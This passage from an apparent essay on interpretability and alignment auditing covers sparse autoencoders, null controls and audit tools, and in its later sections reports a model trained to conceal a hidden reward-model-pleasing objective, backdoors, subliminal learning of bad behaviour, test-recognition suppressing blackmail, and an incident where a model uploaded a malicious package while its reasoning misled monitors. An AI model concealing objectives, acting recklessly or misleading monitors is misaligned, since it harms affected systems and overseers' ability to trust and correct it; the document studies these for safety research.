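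The bias toward familiar features is real, but we can't infer from it how many unfamiliar features we are missing. Suppose a method detects 90% of familiar features and has found 90 of them, along with one unfamiliar feature. The model then has about 100 familiar features. If the method detects 10% of unfamiliar features, the model has about ten of those, but if it detects only 1%, the model has about 100. Nobody knows the detection rate for unfamiliar features.

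Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. This would be odd, but anyone could understand it once it had been found. Others, such as the "xenofold", would stretch across many layers, and no single measurement would capture them. Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two vectors have a midpoint, but they accept that this one would matter only if the model used it.

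### More properties than descriptions

They support their proposal with a mathematical argument about the number of possible distinctions. Any set of a network's internal states defines a possible property, which is true of the states in the set and false of all others. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets, more than there are whole numbers. But a description is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many of these, so most properties have no description.

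Real networks have finitely many states, so every property can in principle be described, if only by listing the states that have it. The argument is then about how long the description must be. Twenty units that can each be on or off have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. Each set of these states counts as a property, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 properties, a number with more than 315,000 digits. With 100 different symbols, there are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, so nearly all the properties need longer descriptions.

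This is true, but it is also true of a row of twenty light switches. It gives the number of properties that a system's states could have, but doesn't show which ones the system uses. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this and call it an empirical question. Training could select mostly familiar properties, as we would expect if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

No real network uses a property that has no finite description. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and a trained network is a finite program with its weights stored in a file. That file and the code that runs it therefore give a finite description of every distinction the network computes.

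The file may be many gigabytes long, so the argument doesn't show whether people can grasp the distinctions a network uses. Networks may use some that take too long to describe in a way that helps anyone. Most of the indescribable properties are arbitrary collections of states with nothing in common, and would be no more useful to a machine than to a person.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

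Sparse autoencoders never rebuild a network's activations perfectly, and the part they miss, which researchers call "dark matter", is a more concrete place to look for such distinctions. It can affect the model considerably. In 2024, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same year, Wes Gurnee found that an autoencoder's errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did.

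In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the errors that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing activations. They found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation, and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Compared with the predictable half of the error, the other half seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had not yet learned. A larger autoencoder may therefore never remove that half, but this doesn't mean that it consists of concepts people don't have.

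A familiar concept can leave a large error if the autoencoder's latents don't fit its shape. Suppose a network places the months on a circle, and the autoencoder has latents for only four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If it can use just one latent at a time, the closest it can get to a month at (0.71, 0.71) is (0.71, 0) or (0, 0.71). Either way, the error is as long as the reconstruction. Someone who studied only these errors would see a regular pattern that no latent explains, even though the pattern comes from the familiar concept of months.

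A newer method leaves a different kind of remainder. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues look for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in a model's answer, and call the set of these patterns J-space. The remainder is everything outside J-space, which is harder for the model to put into words. But it may include ordinary information that doesn't need mentioning, such as the number of words since the last comma.

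An autoencoder's error is the part of a model's activations that its reconstruction leaves out. This error can mix features the autoencoder missed, familiar features whose shape it captures poorly, and noise. To find an unfamiliar concept there, researchers would first have to isolate a recurring pattern and show that the model uses it.

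## Which tie-breakers follow the network, and which follow the reader?

If someone found an explanation built from unfamiliar concepts, researchers would still have to choose between it and familiar ones that fit the network equally well. To break the tie, they may prefer an explanation that has parts they can name, a formula, a linear alignment map or a proof. Some of these criteria depend on facts about the network, and others only on what the reader already knows.

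### Two control questions

We can ask two things about any criterion:

1. Does its verdict change if we replace the network with a random one, or with one that does the task differently?
2. Does its verdict change if the network stays the same and only the reader's concepts change?

A criterion that follows the network should get a yes and then a no. This is a rough sorting device, not an established test.

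Matching a familiar phrase is a tie-breaker that follows the reader. A researcher might prefer Formula 1 for XOR, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), because it matches the phrase "one or the other, but not both". That researcher would prefer it just as much if the network ran Formula 2, and a reader who thinks of XOR as "one without the other" would prefer Formula 2. An interchange intervention follows the network. In the earlier XOR example, the same swap changed one network's output but not the other's, and every reader would see the same result.

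A criterion can also follow neither the network nor the reader. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a standard test for simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether the simplified variables predict their own future values. A model that represents every state as zero contains no information about the system, but it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems because its variables always stay at zero. When the test also required models to preserve certain measurable quantities, the zero model failed for all 129.

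### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in these activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. As with the latents from random networks, the activations still reflected the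 input words, and words like "awful" indicate a negative review.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (1 + all random copies)

With twenty copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all twenty to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 0.095.

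Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The control therefore removes many findings, but not all. BERT may still represent sentiment, because a test with only twenty copies can miss a real difference, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

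Méloux and colleagues say that beating a random network is a very low bar. They want researchers to test an explanation against realistic alternative computations and to report their uncertainty, for example as the set of all explanations consistent with the data.

A criterion can reject every control and still accept labels that further testing doesn't support. In another experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, researchers labelled each sparse autoencoder latent with the next word whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active. A latent passed if that word was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 sham latents failed, including random directions and scrambled copies of real latents. The researchers then removed the strongest real latents one at a time and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the labelled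 word in particular. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of other latents that were active about as often. The labels therefore carried information about what the latents do, but the removal test didn't support more than half of them, though it may have missed some real effects.

### Sorting the criteria

Seven common tie-breakers come out as follows:

| Tie-breaker | Changes with the network? | Changes with the reader? | Reason |
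|---|---|---|---|
| Nameable parts | Hardly | Yes | Random networks also yield latents with clear labels, and a label requires a word the reader knows. |
| Symbolic form | No | Yes | A formula is still a formula if the network does something else, and readers differ in which functions they find basic. |
| Monosemantic features | Partly | Yes | Rotating a layer leaves fewer units that match one concept, but the reader's concepts decide what counts as one. |
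| Linear alignment map | Mostly | No | Scores tend to rise as the network learns the task, but people also chose linear maps for convenience. |
| Predictions on new inputs and interventions | Yes | No | Networks that work differently respond differently, whoever is watching. |
| Coverage of the whole computation | Yes | Not if unlabelled parts count | The network determines how much of its behaviour the explanation reproduces. |
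| Proof-based accuracy bound | Yes | Not once the proof exists | The guarantee can't exceed the network's real accuracy, and a program checks it. |

Linear maps are the hardest to classify. One reason to expect networks to store variables linearly is that each layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights, so it can directly read a variable that lies along one direction. Linear maps can also reveal differences within a network. In the pair-matching network, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps located the equality checks much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference vanished with flexible non-linear maps.

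But linear maps are also quick to train and easy to describe, and neither is a reason to think the network stores a variable linearly. Nor do linear maps fully prevent false successes. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Their results lead them to favour linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify the preference. They advise deciding case by case, depending on whether there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

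Strictly speaking, predictions end a tie instead of breaking it, because they test faithfulness further. They can also rule out candidates that a similarity score accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests proposed translations between the activations of two networks. A popular similarity score compares the two sets of activations as a whole without using the translation, so scrambling the translation with a random rotation doesn't change the score. An acceptance rule that included this score accepted 12 of 20 sham translations between language models. The researchers then altered the activations in one network, carried the change over to the other and compared the effects on the outputs. This test rejected every sham and accepted the genuine translation in all four setups.

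Coverage is harder to measure than the table suggests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on how to tell whether an interpretation is complete, and suggests that statisticians develop a standard measure. The reader's concepts can also affect the figure. If labelled parts account for 60% of a behaviour and unlabelled parts for another 25%, an explanation that includes both covers 85%. If a researcher drops the unlabelled parts as noise, coverage falls to 60% even though the network is the same.

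Proofs depend on people at an earlier stage, because whoever turns the explanation into a program may do so more skilfully when the explanation is familiar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Five other criteria need only a line each:

- **Description length** depends on the network's structure, but also on which concepts the description may take for granted.
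- **Stability across runs** mainly tests the search method, which can return the same wrong answer every time.
- **Training history** is a fact about the network, but circuits can change during training, so a network's past is only a rough guide to its present mechanism.
- **Readability from weights** avoids dependence on a particular set of test inputs, but what counts as readable depends on the reader.
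- **Recurrence across networks** is weak evidence about any one of them: in 30 small networks with perfect accuracy, He and colleagues found that the smallest group of units carrying the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Which virtues concern truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more systematic way to choose between explanations. They begin with the matrix and coset accounts of the card-shuffling networks, which both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Without shared criteria, they write, researchers may suspend judgement or fall back on subjective preferences. Their framework combines virtues from four accounts of explanation:

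- On the Bayesian account, an explanation should make the observed data probable (accuracy), make sharp predictions (precision) and be plausible given what we already know (prior probability).
- On Thomas Kuhn's account, it should also be consistent and simple, cover many phenomena, and succeed on data that weren't available when someone proposed it (fruitfulness).
- On David Deutsch's account, it should be possible to refute and hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it worse.
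- On the nomological account, it should appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that all these virtues indicate truth. When choosing between explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and they do not list familiarity.

There is a strong case that fruitfulness indicates truth, because new data from the network can contradict the explanation. The same goes for co-explanation, the ability to connect several observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two errors a 50% chance but implies that they always occur together. The chance of both occurring is then 50%, compared with 25% if they were independent. If both errors occur, the explanation that connects them gains support. The pizza account of modular addition gained support in this way, because one formula predicted a family of wrong sums.

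To decide whether an explanation is hard to vary, they subtract a penalty for complexity from its accuracy:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders often fail this test, because some latents affect the model's output so little that a researcher could change their values almost freely. A latent's effect on the output is a fact about the network, so being hard to vary is at least partly about truth.

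Precise explanations are useful and easier to refute, but they become more credible only when their predictions succeed. The claim that an output will lie between 90 and 95 is more informative than the claim that it will lie between 0 and 100, but it is also less likely to be true.

Consistency shows a limit of the two control questions. The answer to both is no, because a self-contradictory explanation is wrong for every network and every reader. Consistency is still a sound requirement, but we can't use it to decide which of several consistent explanations is right.

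Simplicity follows both the network and the reader, partly because it can mean different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They measure description length relative to a background theory, which can make it depend on the reader. Suppose a reader knows 1,000 concepts, and picking one takes about 10 bits. An explanation that uses three of them takes 30 bits. A rival explanation uses two concepts the reader doesn't know, which take 200 bits each to define, so it takes 400 bits. Once the reader has learned both concepts, the rival takes only 20 bits and becomes the shorter explanation, even though the network hasn't changed.

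Familiarity can therefore still influence the choice of explanation through the background theory, which also affects an explanation's prior probability. This is reasonable if the background theory consists of evidence about networks, such as the finding that they often represent numbers as points on a circle, but not if it is just the set of algorithms the reader happened to study.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness. They mention tests in which researchers used sparse autoencoder latents to remove knowledge from a model or to build more robust classifiers. Success at such tasks supports an explanation only if the explanation helps because it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighting system would fail this condition, because it would improve people's decisions while giving them a false picture of the model.

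### Legibility as a declared cost

An explanation is for someone, so one that nobody can follow fails, however faithful it is. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view in the dead-salmon paper. They argue that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes, such as predicting the network or controlling it. They ask researchers to specify which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers can then identify the best explanation as the permitted one with the smallest error, instead of choosing by taste.

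Researchers can openly restrict explanations to forms that people can follow. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and recommend taking this into account when deciding which explanations to allow. Suppose the best explanation of any size mispredicts 2% of interventions, and the best one with at most seven parts mispredicts 12%. Reporting both figures shows readers that the size limit raises the error rate by ten percentage points. That increase may be acceptable to someone who needs a rough overview, but not to someone who needs to predict rare failures.

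When two explanations have the same error, choosing the legible one doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't make that explanation more likely to be true either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could state their preferences as prior probabilities. If both explanations predict the test results equally well, the results don't change the odds. A researcher who starts out favouring the legible explanation four to one, about as strong as the bias Lombrozo's students showed towards simple diagnoses, will still be 80% confident in it after the tests. If the researcher states those starting odds, a colleague who started with even odds can see that the tests give no reason to move from 50%.

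The researcher should also say who the explanation is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* separates human interpretability from its four other standards: faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity. It notes that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the field where people use the model, or the reverse. One of its proposed measures is how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. If doctors predict correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 55% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The same explanation might improve engineers' accuracy by 30 points, but its faithfulness to the network would be the same.

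## What can an audit miss if it looks only for what people can describe?

An alignment auditor needs explanations only to judge whether an AI model acts as its developers intend. Most of the work consists of putting the model in simulated situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer, and recording what it does. But a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, and no set of tests covers every situation, so auditors also look for evidence inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that deceptive behaviour may go undetected because of this gap.

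Auditors can miss a known risk if they never create the situation that triggers it. They may know, for example, that a model sometimes deletes files, but never test it on a full disk. They can also miss a risk they have no category for, such as a model writing unsafe code whenever a text has some statistical property that nobody has named. More tests of the usual sort will probably expose the file deletion but may never expose the unsafe code. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring has to rely on categories people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, and that these may capture only part of a model's internal organisation.

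A preference for legible findings makes the second problem worse. Suppose 200 features are active while a model makes a suspicious decision, and 150 of them have labels. An auditor who writes a report from the labelled ones will produce a coherent story whether or not the other 50 drove the decision. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* that informal labelling invites confirmation bias, and that without rigorous tests the result may be "explanation theater".

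### A planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditing methods by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how Marks's team planted the objective:

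1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of that data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

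The result shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model conceals. It provides little evidence about objectives that nobody can describe, because Marks and colleagues had written this one in plain English before the audit began. They had also trained the model on it, so a team could find documents that practically stated the answer.

### The same audit without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with AI agents as auditors. They tested whether an agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that puts a model's activations into English, could find the objective without any training data. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

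That is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. If each audit has a 13% chance of success, ten independent audits would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), though in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

The sparse autoencoder didn't help in this version. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connects them. Both tools were trained only on general text, and an autoencoder is unlikely to form a feature for something that rarely appears in such text.

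The agents' expectations also affected what they found. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than those that could search all of it, although both groups had access to the documents about the Oxford study. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there. They were looking in the wrong place for something they could easily have described.

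The scoring favours legible findings. An agent won only if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. An agent would have lost if it had located the computation behind the odd answers and shown how to switch it off, but couldn't say what the computation represented. That finding might be just as useful for fixing the model. To measure how well agents find risks that have no name, a benchmark would have to plant a behaviour with no convenient description, such as one triggered by a random direction in the activations, and give credit for locating and controlling it.

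### From activations to sentences

NLAs can widen an auditor's search because the auditor doesn't need to start with a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA, its text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This suggested the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with answers in the original language. They doubt they would have thought to ask about the user's language.

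The output stays readable because the developers start training with written summaries. In some early experiments without them, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Another Claude model wrote the summaries, and the researchers say this inevitably introduces unknown biases.

They measure the quality of the reconstruction as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

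The reconstructions from the NLAs in the study captured 60% to 80% of the variation and missed the rest. That share doesn't measure how much of an NLA's description is true. A description of a passage about a Korean dynasty may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. As training continued, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a passage were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

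An NLA's text may also contain information that was not in the activation. The network that writes the text starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so in the auditing test, the information about the Oxford study might have come from the network's own weights instead of the activations. That alone would not easily explain why the result depended on the layer, though. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who had chosen the later layer could have read many fluent explanations without learning the objective.

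A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may not be able to state its trigger even when other tools can detect it.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool that needs less compute, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, they measured how small changes in a layer affect the model's final layer, and averaged these effects over a thousand texts. The averaging favours concepts the model could mention in many contexts over words it is about to say in only one.

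When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, so the lens had found a step that the model used.

J-space, the set of patterns that a few of these word directions can express at once, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, but it can guide what the model does, as an experiment with line lengths shows. The model read a passage with lines of about 46 characters and had to do one of two tasks:

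| Task | Numbers in the lens? | Normal result | Result after replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how long the lines are | Yes | "46" | "65" |
| Continue the passage with lines of the same length | No | Breaks lines at about the right place | Line breaks do not move |

Both tasks required the model to use the line length, but the length appeared in the lens only when the model had to describe it. An auditor who relied on the lens would have missed this ordinary quantity in the other task. A harmful habit could be absent from the lens for the same reason if training had made it automatic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring J-space is enough.

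The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. Sometimes the words it lists make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are looking at noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something they have failed to recognise.

Auditors also tend to search the lens for words they already consider suspicious. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues chose words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the lens and removed their directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of answers in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is strong evidence that recognising the test had suppressed some bad behaviour. The method worked because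 people could see that these words belonged together. They might not have noticed a group of words that had just as large an effect but no obvious theme.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Training data can also carry a trait in a form that people can't read. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers call this subliminal learning. In another experiment, number lists from a model that behaved badly made a copy behave badly too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

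The effect usually disappeared when the two models did not start from the same weights, so the numbers probably don't contain a code that any model could learn. As a simplified example, suppose that one weight affects both a model's preference for owls and the numbers it writes, and starts at 1. Strengthening the first model's preference for owls raises the weight to 1.2, which slightly changes its numbers. A copy that starts at 1 can imitate those numbers by moving its weight towards 1.2, which also increases its preference for owls. A model that uses different weights for owls and numbers can learn the numbers without the preference.

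This means an auditor can't rely on reading the training data alone. The searches that helped the teams find the hidden objective would turn up only numbers here. However, a love of owls is easy to describe, and asking the model about its favourite animal reveals it. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that a model can pick up a familiar trait from data in which people can't see it, but not that models have traits for which people lack a concept.

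### Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

The most readable evidence about a model is often the reasoning it writes before it acts. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents shows how this evidence can mislead. In each incident, a Claude model was taking part in what was supposed to be a simulated hacking exercise, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

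The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In its first report, in July, Anthropic took this as a sign that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without these signs and 88% with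 them, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays either way.

If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, the stronger signs that the target was real should have made it attack less often. But when one line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original upload. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do it instead. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

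A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it, just as a human reader can. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

Even so, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than the replays or its tools for reading activations. It says this is because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That is reasonable if experience has taught researchers how such evidence can mislead, but familiar evidence isn't necessarily more faithful. In this case, the replays helped most in distinguishing between two explanations that fitted the written reasoning equally well.

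### Reporting what has no name

Auditors can rely less on names and still write readable reports. They can start by stating how much their explanation leaves out. An average isn't enough, because a rare computation hardly affects it. If an explanation misses half the variation in one text out of 10,000 and nothing in the others, the average unexplained share is only 0.005%, but the model could misbehave in that one text. Auditors could therefore list the texts with the largest unexplained shares and check whether removing the unexplained part changes the model's behavior.

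Auditors can also flag unusual internal activity without interpreting it, an approach known as mechanistic anomaly detection. A program learns what a model's activations look like on a trusted set of tasks and reports large departures from that pattern. Suppose 20 out of a million answers involve a dangerous computation, and the program flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 18 dangerous answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. People can review that many answers, but they still have to recognise the problem when they see it. The method also fails if the dangerous computation is common in the trusted set, because the program will treat it as normal.

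Interventions can show what an unlabelled feature does. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 40 of 1,000 simulated tasks. Switching off feature 4,071, which has no label, reduces this to 5, while switching off random directions of the same size leaves it near 40. An auditor can report that feature 4,071 contributes to the deletions and recommend monitoring it. Auditors can't test millions of features this carefully, but they can choose which to test by their estimated effect on behaviour. Choosing the features with clear labels would work poorly, because how well a label fits a feature has proved a weak guide to the feature's effects.

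### The case for describable risks

Someone could object that this effort is misplaced because most foreseeable harms are easy to describe. People can recognise blackmail, a deleted database or a stolen password without knowing which computation caused it. Auditors also can act only on what they can state. A company is more likely to delay a release because its model attacked a real system than because one of the model's latents is unusual.

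The security incidents support this view. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, but it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It had already reported milder cases of both biased reasoning and recklessness. The auditors had needed a better test, and they could describe it in ordinary words as a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic had never run such a test. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

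This is a good reason to spend most of an audit on harms that people can name. But a harm that is easy to describe may have a trigger that is hard to describe. Suppose a model deletes files whenever a text has some unnamed property, which occurs in one of every 100,000 texts. An auditor who can describe the deletion still doesn't know which texts trigger it, and running 10,000 ordinary tests gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once.
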